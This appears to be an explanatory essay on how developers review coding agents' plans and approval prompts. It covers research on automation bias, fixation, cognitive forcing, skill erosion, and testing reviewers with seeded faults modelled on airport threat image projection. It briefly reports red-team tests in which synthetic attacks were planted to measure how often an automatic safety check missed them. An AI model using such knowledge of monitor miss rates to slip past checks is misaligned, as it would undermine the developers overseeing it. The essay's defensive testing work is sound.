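*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, along with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, including the wrong ones. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

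The experiment varied three things at random:

- **Extra work:** half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.
- **First impressions:** the first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Pay:** half could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

People who had to enter the right figure marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. A developer who has to explain what is wrong with a plan before the agent will revise it has a similar reason to let a doubtful choice pass. The trade-off would probably be worse in a plan review, because questioning a sound choice takes a few minutes, while a developer who misses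 a bad one can lose days.

Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures had a consistent effect. People didn't become careless after a good start or more alert after a bad one, at least over ten tables.

Beck and colleagues report that a person's attitude to AI, measured in a separate survey at least a week earlier, was the strongest predictor of performance. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjustments for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But more than half of the participants hadn't taken the survey. Attitudes also weren't assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain why they did better.

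The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but this did little harm to their accuracy because most of the scored figures were wrong. Someone who rejected all seven without looking would have been right 57% of the time. With an agent that is usually right, the same scepticism would mostly produce false alarms. This experiment therefore doesn't show that a team should choose its most sceptical developer to review every plan.

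The results for different kinds of error are more useful for plan review. People caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Each rate comes from only a few tables, but the gap is large. People also spent about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones, which suggests that they often saw no reason to look again.

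Most design faults take understanding to recognise. Suppose a plan contains 20 choices and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. About 64% of plans would then have at least one fault. If a reviewer caught and fixed 82% of the faults, 17% of plans would still have at least one. If the reviewer caught only 31%, half of the plans would. Nobody knows the real rates for software plans, but a reviewer who is good at spotting slips could easily approve many flawed designs.

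### What happened when people reviewed an agent's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is closer to the situation of a developer approving a plan. In the study, 248 crowdworkers used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a repair. The agent, built on the now very old GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three had faults. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Only some could edit the plans first.

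Among those who couldn't edit, trust in a plan had almost nothing to do with whether it was sound. Depending on the plan, 3% to 21% of them distrusted a flawed one and 3% to 19% distrusted a sound one. The average was about 13% for both kinds.

The way the researchers graded the plans may explain some of this. The plan for the credit card bill was flawed, but the agent still got the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so people who trusted that plan were usually right. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but it led to the right result in only 6% of such runs because the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even a perfect review of the plan would not have prevented most of these failures. The success rate rose to about 23% when people could check and correct each action.

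The clearest failure was in a currency task, where the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. Between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit, but the plan would have looked fine to anyone who had forgotten it. Developers have a similar problem when a plan depends on behavior of the payment library or database that isn't described in the plan.

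Editing helped a little with this plan. The task succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when people could edit the plan and never when they couldn't. But people also damaged the sound plans, whose average scores fell from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Over all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average plan quality. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

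Developers know their own projects far better than these participants knew the agent, so they should make fewer harmful edits and notice more faults. Still, the study in which 36 people missed a coding agent's hidden defects suggests the problem extends beyond crowdworkers and errands.

Sending a plan back for changes doesn't necessarily make the next review better. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small exploratory study, found signs that people trust a plan more after the model refines it, but don't get better at judging whether it is correct. A developer who has seen the model fix one fault may assume the second version is safe.

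### Fixation on the first design

After reading the agent's plan, a developer may find it hard to think of a different one. Design researchers call this fixation. Anchoring might lead the developer to choose between three and four payment retries, while fixation might keep them from thinking of a design without retries, such as letting customers pay for a year in advance.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI makes fixation worse. They gave 60 people 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as possible for a chatbot's avatar. Everyone saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. A third worked without help, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney.

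According to the study's statistical model, a typical sketch had about 24% of the example's features when people worked without help, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. Both tools seem to have increased fixation, and the difference between them is too small to mean much. Participants may have copied more with either tool because they spent part of their time looking at pictures.

Some participants also shifted their fixation from the example to the AI's own images. A developer who asks an agent for a fresh design because the old one feels limiting runs the same risk. *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on an AI sketching tool, notes that other experiments on generative AI and fixation have had conflicting results. All of this research concerns people coming up with ideas. A reviewer needs many ideas to judge whether a better design exists, but may not need them just to spot a fault.

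### Biases in a developer's working hour

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, looked for biases in ordinary programming. They watched seven students and seven professional developers work on their own projects for an hour each. The participants thought aloud and used whichever language model they liked, mostly ChatGPT. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as reading code, editing it, writing a prompt or adopting a suggestion, and 808 of these involved a language model.

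To decide what counted as a bias, the researchers worked with a cognitive psychologist to narrow a list of 239 to 90, which they sorted into 15 categories. Two of the researchers then labelled the actions according to what each developer did and said, and discussed the labels until they agreed. They also recorded which actions the developer later undid, redid or discarded.

At least one bias appeared in 456 of the 808 actions that involved a model (56%) and in 527 of the other 1,205 (44%). The most common category was choosing a quick result despite its later drawbacks, which occurred in 156 of the actions involving a model. In another 102, developers favoured a suggestion because it came from an automated source.

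Fixation appeared in 76 actions. One developer pasted in ChatGPT's code for reading a file and got an error. She blamed the programming environment and kept running copies of the same code until she noticed that the file path was wrong. Developers later reversed 43% of the actions that involved fixation, compared with 29% of all actions involving a model.

The 56% is not a rate of mistakes. Developers reversed 29.8% of the model-related actions that the researchers called biased, and 29.5% of model-related actions overall, so the label hardly predicted wasted work. Some of the labelled behaviour was harmless, such as thanking ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether language models made these developers more biased. Using the categories from an earlier study of programming without language models, Zhou and colleagues found bias in 47% of actions, compared with 46% in the earlier study.

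The fixation result is more convincing because those actions did lead to more rework. But it comes from only seven people, and most of the actions were far smaller than approving a design. An hour is also too short for many design faults to appear. A developer could accept a poor database structure in the first ten minutes and finish the session without having to undo anything.

### If every project accepted the same choices

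If many developers accept the agent's choices, their projects will start to look alike. Ong and Vikati give an idea of how alike they might become. They sent Claude Code 2,430 prompts in four new software projects, using three models from late 2025 and early 2026. The prompts asked for things like a database or a way to take payments, but never named a tool.

Claude Code chose Stripe for payments in 64 of the 70 answers with a clear choice. For the system that tests and releases code automatically, it chose GitHub Actions in 152 of 162. If 1,000 web shops asked it for a payment service and accepted the answer, about 910 would use Stripe, assuming the same rate. Stripe might be a sensible choice for each shop, but an outage or a price rise there would then affect nearly all of them at once.

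A new model can also change the usual choice. In one of the projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a database tool called Prisma 79% of the time, while the newer Opus 4.6 always chose its rival, Drizzle. A company that accepted both recommendations could end up maintaining two tools for the same job without anyone deciding to.

The agent chose to write its own code in 12% of the answers with a clear choice, including all of those about user logins for the Python project. A reviewer might check that the code works without asking whether the project should have its own login code.

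These results are less general than they might seem from the number of prompts. The 70 payment choices came from two projects, with five wordings, three models and three runs of each, so they are repeated answers to much the same question. We can't tell from the study whether Claude chose Stripe because it suits these projects best or because it appears so often in the training data. Claude also extracted the choices from its own answers, and newer models may choose differently. Most importantly, no developer reviewed the choices, so the study shows what would happen if developers accepted every choice, but not how often they do.

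### A billing plan that works only in euros

Suppose the billing developer's shop sells in euros, and its owner has written a page of requirements, including that customers in Switzerland and Japan should be able to subscribe in their own currencies next year. The agent's plan stores each price as a whole number of euro cents, so €19.99 becomes 1999. Many programmers store prices in cents to avoid rounding errors, so the choice looks careful.

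One reviewer checks whether the parts of the plan fit together:

| Part of the plan | What it does with the stored price | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout page | Divides 1999 by 100 and shows €19.99 | Yes |
| Monthly charge | Charges 1999 euro cents | Yes |
| Refunds | Returns up to 1999 euro cents | Yes |
| Tests | Expect a charge of €19.99 | Yes |

A reviewer who only compares the parts of a plan with one another can't detect an assumption that they all share. If every part assumes that prices are in euros, the parts will fit together even if that is wrong, and the reviewer could spend an hour on the plan and still approve it.

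A second reviewer starts from the owner's requirements and looks for the part of the plan that meets each one:

| Requirement | Where the plan meets it | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Charge subscribers every month | A scheduled job | Yes |
| Keep access until the end of the paid month | An end date for each subscription | Yes |
| Retry failed card payments | Three retries over a week | Yes |
| Accept Swiss francs and yen next year | Nowhere | No |

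The last row leads the reviewer to the stored prices, which have no currency attached. Yen prices have no cents, so a page that divides every price by 100 would show a ¥3,000 subscription as ¥30. At this stage, the agent can fix the plan in a few minutes by adding a currency to each stored price and a rule for how to display it.

If nobody notices that the design handles only euros, the billing system will work until the first Japanese customer subscribes. Adding a currency to the database will be easy, but the developer will also have to find every piece of code written for euros, including the refunds, the sales report and the accountant's Friday export. If they overlook the sales report, it will count ¥3,000 as €30. The old tests won't catch this, because they were written for euros too.

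Suppose the late repair takes two working days, or 960 minutes, and the early one takes 10 minutes. If comparing the plan with the requirements adds 10 minutes to each review, the comparison saves time overall as long as it finds a fault like this in slightly more than one plan in 100.

The comparison can catch a missed requirement only if someone has written that requirement down. If the owner had mentioned Japan only over lunch, the second reviewer would probably have approved the plan too. The requirements also need to come from someone other than the agent, because an agent that didn't think of other currencies when it wrote the plan would probably leave them out of the requirements too. The second reviewer would then be checking the agent's assumptions against each other, as the first one did.

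## Keeping the reviewer's own judgement in use

Comparing the billing plan with the owner's requirements takes about ten minutes, but a reviewer who already likes the agent's design can tick off each requirement without thinking much. Researchers have tested several ways to make people think for themselves before accepting an AI's answer, and some reduce bad approvals. However, people often prefer the methods that help them least.

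### Deciding first, waiting, or asking to see the answer

The best-known experiment predates today's language models. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, and in a quarter of the cases it picked the wrong ingredient. Some people saw each suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first:

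- **Decide first:** they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** the AI's answer appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On request:** the AI's answer appeared only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Answer shown at once | Three designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
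| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs prevented some of the harm from wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people working without AI. None of the three designs was clearly better than the others.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also rejected more of the good suggestions. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time if they saw its answer at once and 67% with the other designs. If those rates held for an agent that is right 95% of the time, making people think first would prevent about one mistake in 100 decisions and cause about five. It would be worthwhile only where accepting a bad choice does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is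 easily true of the decision about how the billing system stores prices, but not of most choices in the plan.

People found the three designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a team that picks a review tool by popularity may pick a poor one.

A developer who designed the whole billing system before reading the agent's plan would lose most of the time the agent saves. But they can first write a sentence on each of the few choices that would be hard to change later. The agent's view could still sway them, since many people in the farming study switched sides after hearing the model's view.

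A forced delay of 30 seconds is minor for one plan, but across 60 permission prompts a day it would add up to half an hour. What people can see while they wait also matters. In the meal experiment, the answer was hidden during the delay, so people had time to form their own. The experiment didn't test locking the "approve" button for 30 seconds with the plan already on the screen.

Rewards might also help, but the evidence is mixed. Rewards combined with immediate feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, while the bonus in Beck and colleagues' study made no consistent difference.

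### Questioning the plan's assumptions

In a newer experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. For each task, a language model had written a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones.

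Before giving their final feedback, one group had to pick a step the AI had written and state the assumptions behind it. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the group that asked "what if" accepted the most. Those two groups differed significantly from each other in statistical terms, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. The claim in the study's abstract that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than the results support.

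A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In this analysis, the assumptions prompt cut the odds of a correct judgement to 0.45 times the odds with no prompt. If 60% of judgements were correct with no prompt, about 40% would be correct with the assumptions prompt.

However, this analysis ranks the four groups in the opposite order to the raw scores. It also shows people doing better on the faulty plans, although everyone did all five tasks and the raw scores show them doing worse on those plans. The most likely explanation is that the adjusted model predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, the prompt helped, and the 60% would rise to about 77%. The assumptions prompt is promising but unproven until someone settles this.

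Interviews with 12 other people illustrate how the prompt could help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When the prompt sent them back to a single step, they noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that the source document didn't contain. In the billing plan, the same question about the stored prices might get the answer "every customer pays in euros". The developer could recognise that as false even if the owner had mentioned Japan only over lunch.

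The assumptions prompt also took less mental effort than the two prompts together. People rated the combination most helpful, but it didn't lead to better judgements.

**Asking the agent for alternatives.** A developer can also ask the agent for a different design, or for the best case against the one it proposed. This takes one message and may raise objections the developer hadn't considered. But there is little evidence that it helps. The closest thing Ghosh and colleagues tested was a "what if" prompt, which didn't help, though it required people to think of the problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues collected remedies for bias from a survey of 22 developers but didn't test them.

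An agent that never considered other currencies could also offer three alternative designs that all work only in euros.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations can make bad advice more convincing, even though they should help people notice it. In the meal experiment, every suggestion came with an estimate of how much carbohydrate the swap would save and how similar it would taste. People who saw the suggestion and estimates immediately were right in only 8% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The experiment didn't test suggestions without explanations, so we can't tell how much harm the explanations did. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations increased reliance on wrong advice, apparently because people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

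Some participants also saw the AI's confidence score whenever it was uncertain, but this made no clear difference. A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate, and someone who wants to finish quickly can ignore it.

A true explanation can still mislead. Avoiding rounding errors is a good reason to store prices in cents, but the developer could find that reassuring without learning anything about yen.

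### Showing what a change affects

A tool can show which parts of the project a choice affects instead of explaining the choice. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a coding tool with a live diagram of the project next to the chat. Each box represents something the software does, such as tracking budgets, and labelled arrows show how the boxes depend on one another. Boxes blink while the agent works on them and stay highlighted after it changes them.

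Sixteen developers used an agent to make three changes to an existing program, each building on the last. Eight had the diagram and eight had only the chat. On questions about the features they had just built, the median scores were 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it, which is no real difference. But the diagram may have changed what people understood. Each group earned 44 points, but 37 of the diagram group's points were for how parts of the program relate, compared with 27 of the chat group's. The chat group did better at finding exact places in the code.

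The clearest difference was in speed. Developers with only the chat took about 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with the diagram kept roughly the same pace, possibly because they had less to work out again each time. The diagram group reported slightly more mental demand and trusted the agent less, though lower trust isn't necessarily a drawback in a reviewer.

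All eight people with the diagram admitted accepting some changes without properly checking them. After 19 updates that marked affected parts of the project, they looked into one of those parts only nine times before moving on. The study had no planted faults, so it doesn't show whether the diagram helps people catch errors. For the billing plan, a similar diagram could at least show that the sales report and the accountant's Friday export both use the stored prices.

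### A second reviewer

A second person may know something that the first doesn't. If each reviewer catches 31% of the faults that take real understanding to spot, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment, two independent reviewers would together catch 52% (1 − 0.69²). In practice the gain will probably be smaller, because some faults are hard for everyone, as some of Anthropic's planted commands seem to have been.

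The second reviewer should therefore bring different knowledge. The accountant can't judge the code but would know that the Friday export must handle yen. Reading the plan before hearing the first reviewer's opinion should also help, since a colleague's opinion can anchor people too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a second human check for consequential actions, and reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. They didn't test either idea.

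### Does supervising agents wear down skill?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs this kind of support because current agents weaken the abilities that oversight depends on. They draw partly on Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they don't practise. They add that training could make the problem worse. If a tired person approves a plan without much thought and the company counts the approval as a success, training on such approvals favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which people examine even less. This could happen without any company intending it. The risk is plausible, but this is a position paper with no experiment showing that it happens.

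Mitchell and colleagues propose having reviewers decide before they see the model's recommendation, and adding delays and short questions at important moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also want reviewers to do some of their usual work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. They say employers should drop targets that reward fast approval. They acknowledge that tracking how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff.

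The claim that AI wears down skill can mean that a developer fails to learn something new, doesn't understand the system an agent built for them, or loses a skill they already had. The evidence is much better for the first two than for the third.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior developers completed two tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write all the code. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The study came out of a research programme at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the result doesn't favour the company's commercial interests.

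How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who let it do everything averaged 39%. Two people who had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have done well anyway.

**Understanding one's own system.** Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant, but in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that edits code directly. They asked 54 computer science students to build a simple web game, half with the agent and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent built a better game in less time but understood their own code much less well. They still preferred the agent.

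Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. But the groups had only seven and six people, respectively, and the first group had known more at the start. Even that group scored below the chatbot group's average, so careful review may not fully replace writing the code.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Students with AI scored 0.89 out of 1 on their coding tasks, and students without it scored 0.69. But only 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of their own code just afterwards, compared with 85% of those without it. The students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which gave them more time to remember their code.

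**Losing an existing skill.** *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland that may be the nearest comparison for an experienced developer. The doctors performed colonoscopies, looking for growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before their centres introduced an AI detection aid, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of the procedures they did without AI, compared with 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The fall is large enough to worry about, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in patients or season could explain some of it.

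In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This study has the same weakness, because the people who asked may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

AI can also teach a skill that lasts. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching while a display showed them the path an expert's instrument would take. They still did better than other trainees after the researchers removed the guidance. These trainees made every stitch themselves, whereas a developer who approves an agent's code doesn't practise writing it.

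Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. The distinction is fair, but the claim about speed is hard to test. The experiments above lasted an hour or two and the colonoscopy study lasted six months, so none of them can show what happens to developers over several years.

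### Could the skill move to specification and testing?

Losing some skills may not matter. Few developers need to remember the exact spelling of every command, and Shen and Tamkin expect such details to become less important than high-level design. A developer who writes code less often could become better at stating what the software must do and testing whether it does.

The *Vibe-GUIDE* study gives this argument some support. All 48 attempts passed their tests within the time limit, although the developers typically scored about 6 out of 16 on understanding what they had built. With good enough tests, people can get working software that they don't understand well. But the researchers wrote those tests, whereas the billing developer has to know that yen have no cents before they can write a test for it.

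There is little sign yet that developers' work is shifting this way. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they worked with AI, they had less control over design and architecture and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported little change in how much they wrote tests, and almost none in fixing bugs or solving hard problems independently. The results for bugs and hard problems don't fit a general loss of skill, though these are developers' impressions of their own work, not measurements of ability.

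Older skills, such as programming, also seem to help people supervise agents. Balepur and colleagues found that students who knew more about web programming understood the agent's code better, even though the agent produced equally good games for novices. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), another survey, found that about half of developers with at least eight years' experience read every line of AI-written code before running it, compared with 10% to 13% of those with less experience. Many of the experienced developers must have learned to program before these assistants existed, and newer developers may not pick up the same habit on their own.

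### A review procedure for the billing plan

The evidence is good enough to suggest a procedure, but not to show that the whole of it works. Three of its seven steps rest on judgement alone:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Before opening the plan, write a sentence each on how to store prices, retry cards and handle cancellations. | Buçinca and colleagues found that thinking first reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions, though only about food. |
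| 2. Find the part of the plan that meets each of the owner's requirements. | Judgement alone |
| 3. For each choice that would be costly to change, write down what it assumes. | Ghosh and colleagues had promising but unclear results with AI-written plans. |
| 4. Ask the agent for a different design and the best argument against its own. | Judgement alone |
| 5. List everything that uses the data the plan changes, including the Friday export. | Chou and colleagues saw signs that a diagram helps people understand how parts relate, in a study of 16 developers. |
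| 6. Ask the agent about any part that the developer couldn't explain to a colleague. | People who asked such questions scored higher in Shen and Tamkin's study, but they were few and chose to ask. |
| 7. If the plan will charge customers, give it to a second person who hasn't heard the first reviewer's opinion. | Judgement alone |

The first six steps might take 40 minutes, compared with the 12 minutes the developer spent on the plan in the billing day. Catching the euro-only prices at this stage saves about 950 minutes of later repairs, so the extra 28 minutes are worth spending if they catch one more fault of that size in every 34 plans. If the second reviewer spends another 20 minutes, the procedure has to catch one more in about every 20 plans. For a small change that is easy to undo, the developer could reasonably stop after the second step.

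## Testing whether the oversight works

A team that adopts the seven-step review still has to find out whether it catches the agent's mistakes. An auditor or customer has a similar problem when a company says that a person approves every important action. None of them can tell whether the oversight works from the numbers that are easiest to pull from a log.

### Why an approval rate can't settle it

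Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 requests, and a well-informed person would refuse 30 of them. One reviewer reads every request. Another reads nothing and clicks "no" on about one prompt in 33. Their answers, which are invented, look like this:

| | Bad requests (30) | Good requests (970) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer refuses | 27 | 3 |
| Careful reviewer approves | 3 | 967 |
| Inattentive reviewer refuses | 1 | 29 |
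| Inattentive reviewer approves | 29 | 941 |

Both approve 97% of requests, the same rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code. The table separates them with two measures:

- **Catch rate:** the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses. It is 90% for the careful reviewer and 3% for the inattentive one.
- **False-refusal rate:** the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses. It is 0.3% for the careful reviewer and 3% for the inattentive one.

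The inattentive reviewer's two rates are equal, as they will be on average for anyone whose answers don't depend on what the request says.

A catch rate means little without the false-refusal rate, because a reviewer can catch every bad request by refusing all requests. Developers who expect a test may also start refusing whatever looks unfamiliar. If the billing developer refused one good request in five, they would block about 12 harmless actions a day and would soon want to turn the prompts off. Anthropic gave only the catch rate, 13.6%, for its experiment with planted commands.

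The Dutch data protection authority recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an algorithm's outcome, but only as a starting point, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. A sudden drop in rejections is worth investigating, but the log can't show whether the agent has improved or the reviewer has stopped checking. Placing a known fault among ordinary items, called a seeded error, tests whether the reviewer still catches mistakes.

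### How airports test their screeners

Airports have long used seeded errors to test X-ray screeners. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system shows at once whether it had inserted one. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Airports generally insert images into the scans of 1% to 4% of bags, and the EU prescribes extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

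In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million inserted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners who found more of the inserted images also found more of the real items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, enough to raise a pass rate of 79% to about 85%.

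The inserted images therefore measure a real ability but overstate it. Screeners found a larger share of the images than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90% will probably find fewer than 90% of actual threats.

### Planting faults in an agent's requests

A team can seed permission prompts, plans and finished code with faults in much the same way. The best source of faults is the team's own history: commands that someone rightly refused, plans that took a lot of work to fix, and near misses. The billing team might use a database change aimed at "shop-main" instead of the test copy, or a plan that leaves out refunds.

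The mix of faults in the test affects the result. People in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught slips far more often than errors that took real understanding to spot, so a test made up of slips would make a weak reviewer look better than they are. If an automatic check is running, the team should leave out commands it would block, since those wouldn't normally reach a person.

A seeded fault must do no harm if the reviewer misses it. In a live project, the program should run nothing after a seeded prompt, whatever the reviewer answers, and then show the agent's real request. Plans need more care, because a developer may approve one, start the agent and leave for the day. The program must restore the original plan and tell the developer what was wrong with the altered one before it lets the agent start. Someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of every seeded fault, so that none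 ends up in the shop.

Reviewers should know that tests take place, as the airport screeners did, but not when. Deciding at random whether to include a test with each request keeps the timing hidden. It also tests the same person early and late in a session, which Anthropic's experiment didn't do.

Feedback should follow the answer immediately. A developer who missed the fault needs to see what the command would have done.

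### Do the tests make people more vigilant?

Seeded errors might improve attention as well as measure it, because they make bad items less rare and show people how well they are catching them. The best evidence for this is still Becker and colleagues' finding that planted targets helped people notice rare ones.

The airport data are harder to interpret. The average detection rate rose to about 90% over the four years. Experience, training or better recruitment could explain the rise, but so could familiarity with the images, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate these causes and had no comparison group without inserted threats.

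Regular tests don't prevent performance from declining within a shift either. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners got worse at detecting inserted threats after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### Drawbacks of seeded errors

Reviewers can learn to recognise a test. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which baggage screeners judged about a third of the inserted images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could make threat image projection less effective. A planted command may also stand out if it is unrelated to the agent's current task.

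A team therefore has to keep replacing the faults it plants and keep some of them secret. Anthropic took a similar approach when testing auto mode's automatic check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded and kept a second set secret. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the secret set, the check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. This is much better evidence of improvement than a higher score on attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in real work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

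False reassurance is a more dangerous problem. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as inserted images may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that no image was inserted. Similarly, a developer who refuses a command and then sees "this was not a test" could relax and approve it on the second attempt, even though the message means the danger may be real. The message should tell the developer to treat the request as genuine. Airports also run covert tests with real objects, partly to keep screeners expecting real threats.

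Seeding also changes the conditions it measures by making faults more common. At the 2.9% rate in Buser and colleagues' study, planted faults would be 29 times as common as dangerous commands that occur once in 1,000 prompts. If a company seeds faults only during the month of an audit, the catch rate it measures may not hold after the audit.

The airport system couldn't measure false refusals. It recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those broke the rules on liquids or electronics. A software team can do better by having a colleague review the refused requests each month and count the ones that should have been approved.

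### How many seeded errors a test needs

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%. The true catch rate could be quite different, because 20 is a small sample. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval is 48% to 85%, so the reviewer might miss half of all bad requests or only one in seven. Even a score of 20 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of 84%.

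The next table shows how the range narrows when the observed rate stays at 70%. The last column assumes that the billing developer answers 60 prompts a day and that the team seeds them at the airport's rate, or about 1.7 seeded prompts a day.

| Seeded errors | 95% interval | Working days for one developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% to 85% | 12 |
| 50 | 56% to 81% | 29 |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | 58 |
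| 200 | 63% to 76% | 115 |

**Detecting a decline.** A team may care more about whether the catch rate has dropped since last year. For a fall from p₁ to p₂, the number of seeded errors needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from setting a 5% risk of seeing a change that isn't there and an 80% chance of noticing a real one. For a fall from 70% to 50%, n = 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 in each period. With 20 in each, the team would notice a fall of that size about one time in four. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 in each period.

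Cutting the number of prompts makes testing harder. If only three requests a day reach a developer, seeding them at the same rate would take more than four years to produce 90 tests. With 25 such developers, it would take about two months. The team should test the same people in both periods, because a change of staff could look like a change in attention.

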